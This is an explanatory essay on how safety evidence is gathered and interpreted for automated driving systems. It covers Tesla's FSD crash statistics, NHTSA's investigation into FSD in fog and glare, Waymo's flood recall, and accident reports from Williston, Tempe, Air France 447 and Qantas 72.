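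Tesla has published its own safety comparisons. According to a letter from US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, which relies heavily on a Reuters investigation, Tesla's finance chief called a car using Full Self-Driving (FSD) "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and chief executive Elon Musk displayed a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. The senators object that Tesla counted airbag deployments in its own cars but compared them with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. This favours Tesla because the second category is broader. Comparing Tesla's fairly new cars with the whole US fleet also favours Tesla, because many cars in the fleet lack modern safety features. These objections leave the size of any safety advantage unknown, but they do not show that FSD is more dangerous than human driving.

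Neither correction would show how FSD performs in fog. Drivers choose when to use it, and a cautious driver who sees a fog bank ahead may take over. Any miles and crashes in the fog then count as manual driving. A less cautious driver leaves the system on, so crashes with FSD in fog reflect who was driving as well as the weather.

### Which crashes enter the count

Even the number of crashes counted depends on how recently FSD must have been active. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at impact or within the previous five seconds. The Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. NHTSA also began with 30 seconds for its inquiry into FSD in poor visibility, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), but cut this to 15 seconds in its letter of July 2026.

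At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds and 870 metres in 30. Suppose FSD drives towards a hazard hidden by glare, and the driver notices and takes control seven seconds before impact. Tesla's statistics would exclude this crash, while both of NHTSA's definitions would include it. But longer windows also count crashes that drivers caused by themselves after switching the system off.

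To record crashes, Tesla relies on data that its cars transmit automatically, but a severe crash can destroy the transmitter. Senator Markey's office says this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Police, relatives or journalists may still report such a crash, but an automatic count will tend to miss some of the worst ones.

For other crashes, the manufacturer knows the details and the public does not. The senators write that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts crash details from its reports under the order, claiming they are confidential business information. NHTSA's chief counsel can review such claims. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise the same problem with federal records on three further deaths. Outside researchers who cannot read the description of a crash may be unable to tell whether fog or glare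 played any part, though NHTSA can still investigate.

It can even be uncertain whether the system was on. In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that his statement was the main evidence, and that investigators had not independently confirmed it. The car's logs might show whether FSD was on, but until someone reads them, it is unclear whether the crash belongs in the statistics on FSD.

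### Pausing service in storms

A company that runs its own driverless taxis can keep them off the road in the worst weather. Waymo stopped its service in the San Francisco Bay Area at 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, ahead of heavy rain and coastal flooding. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This is sensible, but it also changes what we can learn from the fleet's crash rate. The invented numbers below, in crashes per million miles, show how.

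| | Ordinary weather | Storms | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, 2% of miles in storms | 4 | 12 | 4.16 |
| Driverless fleet, 2% of miles in storms | 2 | 40 | 2.76 |
| The same fleet, pausing in storms | 2 | – | 2.00 |

The fleet that pauses in storms has 52% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. This figure is correct, and pausing prevents crashes. But if the same cars drove in storms, they would crash more than three times as often as people, and no statistic from the pausing fleet could show this. Even if the fleet kept driving, the overall average would hardly show it, because the fleet's crash rate would still be 34% below the human rate. A fair comparison would use human crashes from the same hours and streets. Here, that gives 2 crashes for the fleet to every 4 for human drivers, but only in ordinary weather.

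Despite pauses in service, some cars are still on the road when the rain starts, and the little evidence available comes from those hours. The mileage driven in floodwater is not available, so no one can calculate a failure rate. The Los Angeles Times also analysed the incidents involving Waymo vehicles in NHTSA's records and found that the vast majority caused no injuries. Those incidents happened in conditions in which Waymo had chosen to operate.

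A company that keeps its taxis off the road in bad weather also collects fewer examples of those conditions, although it can gather them on test drives without passengers. Waymo began its service in Denver in September 2026 and was still testing its vehicles in snow and other winter conditions in November.

### Nine crashes in fog, glare and dust

NHTSA can examine what went wrong in individual crashes, so its inquiry into Tesla does not depend on crash rates. On 17 October 2024, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. The opening summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

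FSD relies entirely on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began moving away from a combination of cameras and radar in mid-2021, it introduced the degradation detection system, its runtime monitor for camera visibility. The other safeguard is the driver. In its first letter to Tesla, in November 2024, NHTSA suspected that drivers might not know they were responsible for selecting the operational design domain. Waymo decides when it is too wet for its vehicles to drive, but a Tesla driver has to make that decision alone, often at speed.

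NHTSA narrowed the alleged defect during its inquiry. At first, it alleged that the system's engineering controls failed "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility, which could cover almost anything from perception to braking. By March 2026, it alleged that the degradation detection system failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. This is easier to investigate because NHTSA has to show that visibility was poor and that the warning was missing or late, but not why the network failed to detect what was ahead.

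NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, after 17 months (its target is eight), and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. It learned of seven through reports under the Standing General Order or in the media, and of two through Tesla. According to its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it had reviewed the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

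Tesla's answers also revealed other crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD "lost track of or never detected" a vehicle ahead. If the network never detected the vehicle, the image may not have contained enough information, or the network may have had too few similar examples. If it detected the vehicle and then lost it, the earlier frames did contain enough information, so the later frames are more useful for finding the cause. The summary does not give the number of crashes of each type.

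The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it to NHTSA until 27 June 2024, almost seven months later. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. Tesla's later analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA does not explain whether "affected" means an avoided crash, a slower impact or only an earlier warning, and it reports no such effect for the other six.

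NHTSA opened the engineering analysis with a second summary that has the same title and date, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including newer model years. NHTSA's concern also extended to the degradation detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated", so the agency did not assume that the update had solved the problem. At the time, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, so nobody outside the company could compare crashes before and after. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

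### How many crashes might be missing

Whether nine crashes among millions of cars is a low rate depends on how far the cars drove with FSD on in fog, glare or dust. The rate would be 0.9 crashes per million miles if they drove 10 million miles in those conditions, and 0.009 if they drove a billion. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by weather, so even a complete answer would leave the rate very uncertain.

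The count of nine crashes may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. A company can search its records for crashes in fog only if a person or program has labelled them as foggy. The true number would be 15 if Tesla found 60% of the relevant crashes, or 30 if it found 30%. NHTSA does not estimate what share Tesla found.

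A search that relied on the car's own record of poor visibility would miss the crashes that matter most, those in which the degradation detection system detected nothing. NHTSA's 2024 definition of a relevant crash included conditions that the vehicle had detected and conditions that consumers had alleged. The July 2026 definition adds conditions identified in assessments after the incident. This closes part of the gap, but only where someone has carried out an assessment.

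### The letter of July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests for information. Together they are a fairly complete list of what an outsider would need to know to judge a runtime monitor.

The letter's most direct request concerns the training data for two versions of the monitoring software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, NHTSA asks for the size of the training, validation and test datasets and the number of examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks for ten randomly chosen examples of every condition that triggers the failsafe. The agency has called these conditions common since its first letter, and the counts would help show whether they are also common in Tesla's training data. A low count of foggy examples would support the explanation that the monitor was trained on too few of them. If the count is high, investigators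 would have to look for another cause, such as the threshold or the limits of what the cameras can record.

The counts apply only to the monitor. A separate part of FSD has to find the vehicle ahead, and its training set may contain little fog even if the monitor's contains a lot. Ten examples per condition could reveal an obvious mistake, such as labels that mix up haze and a dirty lens, but they are far too few to show whether the dataset covers dense fog at night.

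NHTSA also asks for the monitor's threshold and the number of true alarms, false alarms, degraded scenes it missed, and good scenes it passed correctly. From these four counts, investigators can calculate the share of degraded scenes the monitor catches and the share of good scenes in which it raises an alarm. They would still have to ask how common degraded scenes were in the test. If half the frames in a test are degraded, 95% of a monitor's alarms can be correct, even if only about 2% of the same monitor's alarms are correct on the road, where degraded frames are rare.

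NHTSA also asks Tesla about every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. For each one, it requests the technique, the test results and any trade-offs, including changes in the number of missed hazards. Unnecessary braking is worth reducing because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. But if engineers reduced it only by raising a threshold, the monitor would also have missed more real hazards or recognised them later. Tesla's answer could show whether it measured this effect.

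NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and requests any tests of whether drivers still noticed it. A less intrusive alert makes sense if most alarms are false, but drivers are more likely to miss a real one. For every alert, Tesla must state the confidence threshold that triggers it and whether the driver can dismiss it. NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it first appears, and how long it then takes to issue an alert. Even a monitor with a high detection rate is of little use if the alert comes too late for the driver to respond.

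For each crash, Tesla must provide the available video and logs, the software version, the speed at impact, the number of visibility alerts during the drive, and the time between the last alert and the crash. NHTSA also wants Tesla to assess whether a newer camera feature, "Direct Photon Count Capability", would have improved detection and the system's response, or to explain why it cannot. To assess this properly, Tesla would need the original sensor data from the crash in a form that the newer software can use. If a car kept only compressed video, Tesla might be unable to reconstruct what the feature would have received.

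On 5 August, Tesla asked NHTSA for more time to answer its questions, and the agency agreed the next day. According to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the deadline moved from 12 August to 23 September for eight answers, including those on individual crashes, alert thresholds and false alarms. Tesla said it needed six more weeks to locate and compile the material. The answer on training data was still due in August.

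The public may not see much of either set of answers. When Tesla responded to the first letter in December 2024, it asked NHTSA to keep the marked information confidential "in perpetuity". NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that no public version of a later response is available because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. In October 2026, after both deadlines had passed, Digital Trends still described the inquiry as under way. The agency's 18-month target for this stage runs to September 2027.

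### Tesla's position

In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argues that competitors could use its answers to improve their own technology and investigations, because the answers explain in detail how FSD works in reduced visibility, what data Tesla's cars record and how the company investigates incidents. Tesla adds that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand. The argument about competitors is somewhat persuasive for software and test methods. It is harder to apply to the basic facts of a crash, such as whether there was fog and when the last alert came, because a competitor would learn little from them.

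Tesla's main technical answer to glare is the photon-counting feature, which it described on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras. The claim is plausible for some images. Software that turns a camera's raw measurements into an ordinary picture can discard detail in very bright areas, and a network that receives the raw measurements may still be able to use that detail. However, the feature cannot restore detail in saturated pixels, and it helps less in fog and dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla to what extent the feature reduces or eliminates such problems, and which cars have it.

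Musk has said that Tesla's cameras became so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes this public explanation, in which he also says that humans, too, drive with eyes and "biological neural nets". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* quotes private messages in which Musk accepted that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, and Musk was writing to its editor.

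Musk's argument about noise has some merit, since a second sensor can mislead a system that combines the readings badly. But a car could drive better on average without radar and still drive worse in fog, which barely affects radar. A system could in principle give radar little weight on clear days and more in fog, if it recognised the fog. The comparison with human eyes is less helpful, since people also crash in fog and low sun.

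NHTSA has requested the messages, tests and data behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it regards as particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek concludes that the document almost certainly shows that radar detects things cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title. The document could instead report that radar helped in a few cases and caused more trouble in others.

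The July letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, with a question about whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla said its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concluded that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". At that rate, the fleet covers about 200 million miles a day, and if one mile in a thousand were foggy, it would drive through 200,000 miles of fog. But to learn from that driving, Tesla must also recognise which recordings are useful, store them, label them where the training method needs labels, and train on enough of them. The labelling problems that Tesla described to NHTSA concern crashes, which should be easier to find than ordinary minutes of fog.

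On 21 November 2026, Tesla announced the first release of FSD version 15 and claimed a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) also claim better speed control in bad weather and better avoidance of deep standing water. A 25-fold improvement means that 4% of the earlier interventions remain. If fog had accounted for 3% of them, Tesla could reach that figure without any improvement in fog. The notes also mention less strict monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster driving profiles. This weakens the safeguard that matters most when the degradation detection system gives no warning.

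### A car that detected the water and drove on

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, and Waymo estimates that all of them have the defect.

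Waymo defines the defect by how the car responds to flooding. On faster roads, the car may slow down but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. Since the car had at least part of the relevant information, training its detector on more pictures of flooded roads might have made no difference. In the Tesla crashes, by contrast, NHTSA suspects that the system did not recognise in time that its view was poor.

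Perception may still have contributed. Water hides the road beneath it, so a camera image does not show how deep the water is. The car may have detected the flood correctly but underestimated its depth. Or it may have judged the depth well enough, but its planning software gave too much weight to the risk of being hit from behind if it stopped on a fast road. Slowing down instead of stopping is a reasonable compromise only when the water is shallow. Replaying the drive with different depth estimates and stopping rules might distinguish these explanations. Waymo left the "cause of the defect" field blank on the recall form.

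On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could run, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. This immediate remedy reduced the cars' operational design domain but did not change the network. Because Waymo owns the whole fleet, it could apply the restriction to every car that day, without waiting for owners to install anything. The final remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the report on 6 May. Until it was deployed, a car that met an unexpected flood on a fast road could presumably make the same mistake.

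### Floods after the recall

Storms flooded roads about a month later. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported on 25 May that Waymo cars had again driven on flooded roads during the previous week. Footage from Atlanta showed one standing in water almost up to its headlights. The restrictions had not kept every car out of floodwater, but they may still have served their stated purpose, because they applied to faster roads and the report does not give the speed limit on the Atlanta road. Waymo suspended service in response and was also working on further software safeguards.

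On 18 November, downtown San Francisco received 58.7 millimetres of rain, nearly as much as the city gets in an average November. Waymo had watched the storm approach for hours and had reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). It suspended the service shortly after 11 a.m., but by the mayor's count at least five cars had become stranded in flooded streets. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded intersection, and Waymo's remote operators took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane.

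Passers-by filmed stationary cars blocking traffic. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes them as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through the water. If the water had disabled the cars, they had driven too far into it, much as in April. If they stopped because their software classified the water as too deep, they did what the car in April should have done, although they obstructed other traffic. The videos cannot show which happened, and the reason may differ between cars. Waymo's logs should show whether each car's software had commanded a stop before the car lost the ability to move.

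The reports from April and November also do not show whether Waymo changed how its cars respond to water between them. A lower threshold for stopping would make a car less likely to drive into a deep flood but more likely to block a street because of a shallow one. Stopping too readily could also cause a collision on a fast road at night or delay an ambulance during a storm.

Five days later, Waymo stopped the service itself before the next storm arrived, instead of leaving the decision to the cars. It had discussed the forecast with the city for several days and said that the pause would help keep streets clear for emergency crews. Such a pause depends on a forecast, so it offers no protection against a burst water main or an unpredicted cloudburst.

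## Accident reports from road and air

NHTSA's public summaries give only a sentence or two about each Tesla crash in fog or glare. Safety investigators can learn much more because they examine the wreck, interview witnesses and read the logs, usually with the manufacturer's help. They investigated two road crashes, at Williston and Tempe, in which cars did not respond in time to something in front of them. They also investigated two airliner accidents, Air France 447 and Qantas 72, in which conventional software, with rules written by engineers, received false sensor readings.

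### Williston: no sign of the truck in the log

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east near Williston, Florida, at 74 miles per hour when an oncoming truck turned left across its lanes. The car hit the side of the semitrailer and passed underneath it, which tore off the roof and killed the driver. Tesla's Autopilot was controlling the speed and steering.

NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) offers little support for the popular explanation that the camera could not distinguish the pale trailer from the bright sky. The weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness driving behind the truck said that glare was not a problem. Direct glare is therefore unlikely, although a white trailer can blend into a bright sky even with the sun behind the camera. Images from the last few seconds before the crash would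 have shown the contrast, but the images investigators recovered from the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event.

The car had also stored 53 variables, such as speed and steering angle. Only Tesla had the software to read them, so investigators relied on the company to retrieve and interpret the data.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 41 min | The trip began |
| 1 min 51 s | The driver set the cruise speed to 74 mph, his last recorded action |
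| 1 min 35 s | From here on, the cruise control detected no vehicle ahead |
| Up to 10.4 s | The two drivers could see each other, by NTSB's calculation |
| 0 s | Impact, with no braking or steering by the driver or the car |

The log contains no sign that the car identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or a stationary object. Several faults could have caused this. The image may have had too little contrast, or the software may not have recognised a trailer from the side. The radar may also have missed the truck, which would matter because the car braked for objects it could not classify only if both the camera and the radar detected them.

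NTSB explains the failure by the system's design: it "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". NHTSA's track tests support this. The Model S avoided a collision in most tests where it approached another car from behind, but neither it nor a Mercedes responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. None of the manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. If the car would have failed to brake for a crossing truck under any sky, the bright sky is not needed to explain the crash. But this explanation applies to crossing vehicles in general and does not establish how the software processed the sensor data from this particular truck. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes another fatal crash into a semitrailer with Autopilot on, in Delray Beach, Florida,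 in March 2019.

The Board gave two probable causes for the Williston crash: the truck driver failed to yield, and the car's driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

Even the human part of this account is incomplete. The Board's findings state that investigators could not determine why the driver was inattentive, while the probable cause attributes his inattention to overreliance. Both can be true if overreliance explains why he felt free to look away and the unknown reason is what he was doing instead. The truck driver refused to be interviewed, and some data from the truck's engine controller were unavailable because the truck had moved the day after the crash.

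### Tempe: one person, several labels

Investigators had far more data on the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the system reported no sensor faults. Uber gave investigators the recorded data and a playback of what the sensors had detected. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from them:

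| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
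| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but never labelled her a pedestrian. To predict where an object would go, the software combined the object's previous positions with a typical goal for its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. The changing labels did so much harm because a written rule discarded the previous positions whenever the label changed. The software therefore repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object that had never moved. Objects labelled "other", meaning unknown, had no goal either, so the software treated them as stationary.

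A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would probably still have allowed the car to stop in time. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact, and braking within the limits Uber had set would have stopped it in about 42 metres.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around Herzberg, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. Another written rule then suppressed braking for one second while the system checked the hazard and waited for the operator to act. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and for such cases the design called only for an alert and a gradual slowdown. The operator took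 the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The pause and the braking limits made a large difference. Police estimated that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have stopped it in about 21 metres, and it had about 22 metres left. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

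NTSB could therefore explain almost everything that followed from the labels, but much less about the labels themselves. It attributes them to Herzberg crossing away from a crosswalk and to a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Yet the same report says that the software could predict such a crossing if it consistently labelled someone a pedestrian. A missing rule for predicting these crossings would not explain why it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle. The classifier may have used the position of the crosswalk as a clue, much as some image networks use grass to recognise cows, or its training data may have contained too few people pushing bicycles. NTSB lists the sensors and possible labels used in classification, but does not describe how the software chose between the labels.

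Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This suggests that better software could have prevented the crash. However, Uber had changed the software extensively by then, so the result does not show which changes mattered or what had been wrong with the original classifier.

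Volvo simulated what its own emergency braking would have done if Uber's system had not switched it off. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

Investigators also used the logs to check the operator's account. She told them she had been watching and using the system's tablet just before the crash, but its records show no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme, and a camera recorded her looking down for about five of the last six seconds.

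The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The changing labels appear in the findings, where the Board criticises Uber for not managing the risk from its system's known limitations, but not in the statement of probable cause.

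### Stationary cars at night

NTSB's 2026 report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes in darkness, which is closer to poor visibility than the clear afternoon at Williston. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles in separate crashes that killed three people in total. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. According to Collision Repair Mag, investigators found no braking or steering by the drivers or the system just before the impacts.

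At about 9:50 p.m. in San Antonio, the Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. Newsday reports that another driver told investigators the Honda's tail lights and hazard lights were off. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, this driver changed lanes in time to avoid it. At least one person could therefore see the unlit car early enough, but this does not show how well the Ford's sensors could detect it.

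The second crash happened at about 3:20 a.m. in a work zone in Philadelphia. The NTSB attributes it to the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction from overreliance on the automation. The car was travelling about 27 miles per hour over the speed limit, which BlueCruise permitted, and the NTSB lists this as a contributing factor. In its statement of cause, the NTSB does not mention why the car failed to brake for the stationary vehicles. After the two crashes, it recommended measures including better driver monitoring, performance standards, and requirements for recording crash data.

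### Air France 447: a disconnection that worked as designed

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris entered ice crystals over the Atlantic. The crystals probably blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The speed displayed on the captain's side dropped from about 275 knots to 60, and the speed on the standby instrument dropped a few moments later. These readings were false, because the aircraft had not slowed that abruptly.

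*Final Report* (2012), a presentation by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), describes what happened next. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to "alternate law". A control law is a set of written rules that convert the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Flight Safety Foundation explains that the system rejected the air data as designed and that alternate law gave fewer protections against leaving the safe range of flight. Investigators could therefore trace the disconnection and the change of law back to the bad readings, using rules that engineers had written in advance.

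The crew now had to fly the aircraft by hand. The captain had left the cockpit, and the pilot flying made a nose-up input. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the bureau's finding that "inappropriate control inputs" destabilised the flight path. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for it, and were late to recognise the deviation from the flight path. The aircraft stalled and fell into the ocean, killing everyone on board.

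The software on Air France 447 did what a runtime monitor should do. It detected that its inputs were unreliable, stopped using them and handed control to the pilots. The crash shows that even a timely handover can end in an accident if the people who take over misread the situation. In the Tesla crashes in reduced visibility, NHTSA suspects that the monitor gave no warning or a late one.

Some of this explanation is inference. The BEA calls the obstruction by ice "likely", since nobody could inspect the ice afterwards. The recorded data show what the pilot did with the controls, but his reasons are harder to establish, just as it is hard to tell from a network's output why the network produced it.

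### Qantas 72: a traced command and an unexplained sensor

On 7 October 2008, another A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. One of its three air data inertial reference units began to send out brief false values, or spikes, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011). These units supply data such as speed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls, so the flight control computers push the nose down when they receive a dangerously high value.

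Two minutes after the spikes began, the computers pitched the aircraft down, although it was flying normally. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling, FlightGlobal reports. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. A second, weaker pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

Investigators found a gap in the computers' filter against false values. After a spike, the filter kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then resumed accepting new readings, so a second spike at exactly that moment could get through. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, a blog post, quotes the bureau's conclusion that the algorithm could not handle multiple spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*, a summary of the investigation, adds that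 engineers had unintentionally introduced this weakness in an earlier redesign. In their safety assessment, they had considered a pitch-down caused by false angle-of-attack data, but not the sequence of spikes that produced it here.

This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. At that rate, the chance of seeing a case in 10,000 hours of test flying would have been about 1 in 2,800. Software written by programmers can also behave well in extensive use and still fail on a rare input. However, once investigators found the gap, the manufacturer could redesign the algorithm to close it.

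The cause of the spikes is still unknown, although the investigation took more than three years and the faulty unit was available for testing because the aircraft had landed. The summary reports that the fault probably involved the way the unit's processor packaged and queued its data. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* notes that the unit's manufacturer had not identified this kind of failure in its analysis. Investigators considered many possible triggers, including a cosmic particle, but could not establish one. FlightGlobal quotes their judgement that a software or hardware fault, environmental factors and electromagnetic interference were all probably not responsible. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports their conclusion that a "rare type of internal or external trigger event" probably started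 the spikes.

### The four investigations compared

| | Williston | Tempe | Air France 447 | Qantas 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous input | Truck crossing the car's path | Person pushing a bicycle away from a crosswalk | Conflicting airspeeds, probably from iced probes | Brief false angle-of-attack values |
| Kind of software | Camera and radar recognition, learned share unclear | Classifier, probably learned, followed by written rules | Written rules | Written rules |
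| Recorded | Speed, controls and system status, but no images of the crash | Sensor data, labels, predicted paths and video | Flight data, including airspeeds | Flight data; the faulty unit survived |
| Traced | Lack of any response, and a general design limit | From the labels to the late response | From the airspeeds to the disconnection | From the spikes to the pitch-down |
| Left open | Why the sensors or software missed this truck | Why the labels were wrong and kept changing | The crew's reasons | What triggered the spikes |
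| Stated cause | Truck driver's failure to yield and car driver's inattention; Autopilot's design contributed | Operator's distraction; Uber's safety management contributed | Inconsistent airspeeds, then the crew's control inputs and late recognition | Faulty data unit and a gap in the flight control algorithm |

In both air accidents in the table, investigators traced how the bad reading led to the aircraft's automatic response, but in neither road accident could they explain why the car failed to recognise what was in front of it. One might conclude that investigators can explain written software but not learned software.

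The cases differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the matter. The images from Williston were missing, and without them investigators could not have traced the decision of a hand-written program either. The tasks also differ, since an air-data algorithm receives a few numbers with a known meaning, whereas recognising a trailer requires a calculation over a whole image. Engineers have never written reliable rules for recognising everything on a road, so there is no conventional system for a fair comparison.

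The cause of a fault in conventional equipment can also remain unknown. In the Qantas case, for example, investigators could not find the condition that triggered the sensor unit's fault. A neural network's error may be much easier to reproduce, because a network with fixed weights gives practically the same output each time it runs on the same stored input. The error is still hard to explain, because the calculation contains no line comparable to the 1.2-second rule that an engineer can identify as the mistake.

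The Tempe crash provides better evidence, since both kinds of software probably ran in the same car and the same investigators had access to the same logs. They could use the written rules to explain the discarded positions, the one-second pause and the weak braking, but they gave little explanation of the classifier's errors. This weakly supports the claim that learned components are harder to explain. The NTSB did not need to explain those errors to make useful recommendations, so the difference may partly reflect what it chose to investigate.

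After Tempe and Qantas 72, engineers reduced the danger without fully explaining the original error. Uber changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes, so that unstable labels would do less harm. Airbus changed its algorithm to withstand repeated spikes, whatever had triggered them. Both fixes were in hand-written code that processes the unreliable output, so engineers could say exactly what the new rule would do. An end-to-end network may have no separate step like this to fix.

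It is hard to tell from the stated causes how much the recognition errors mattered. The Board treated Uber's system as experimental software that everyone expected to fail at times. On that view, safety depended on the operator and the other safeguards, so their failure deserved the most attention. The Board found that the operator could probably have prevented the crash. A correct label several seconds earlier could probably have prevented it too.

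### What a few severe accidents leave out

Investigators choose accidents for full reports largely by severity, and severe accidents are not typical of failures. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The classifier may have reclassified the same object repeatedly on many of those drives without any harm, but the accident report covers only the drive on which someone died, so readers cannot use it to estimate how often the error occurs or how often an attentive operator corrects it.

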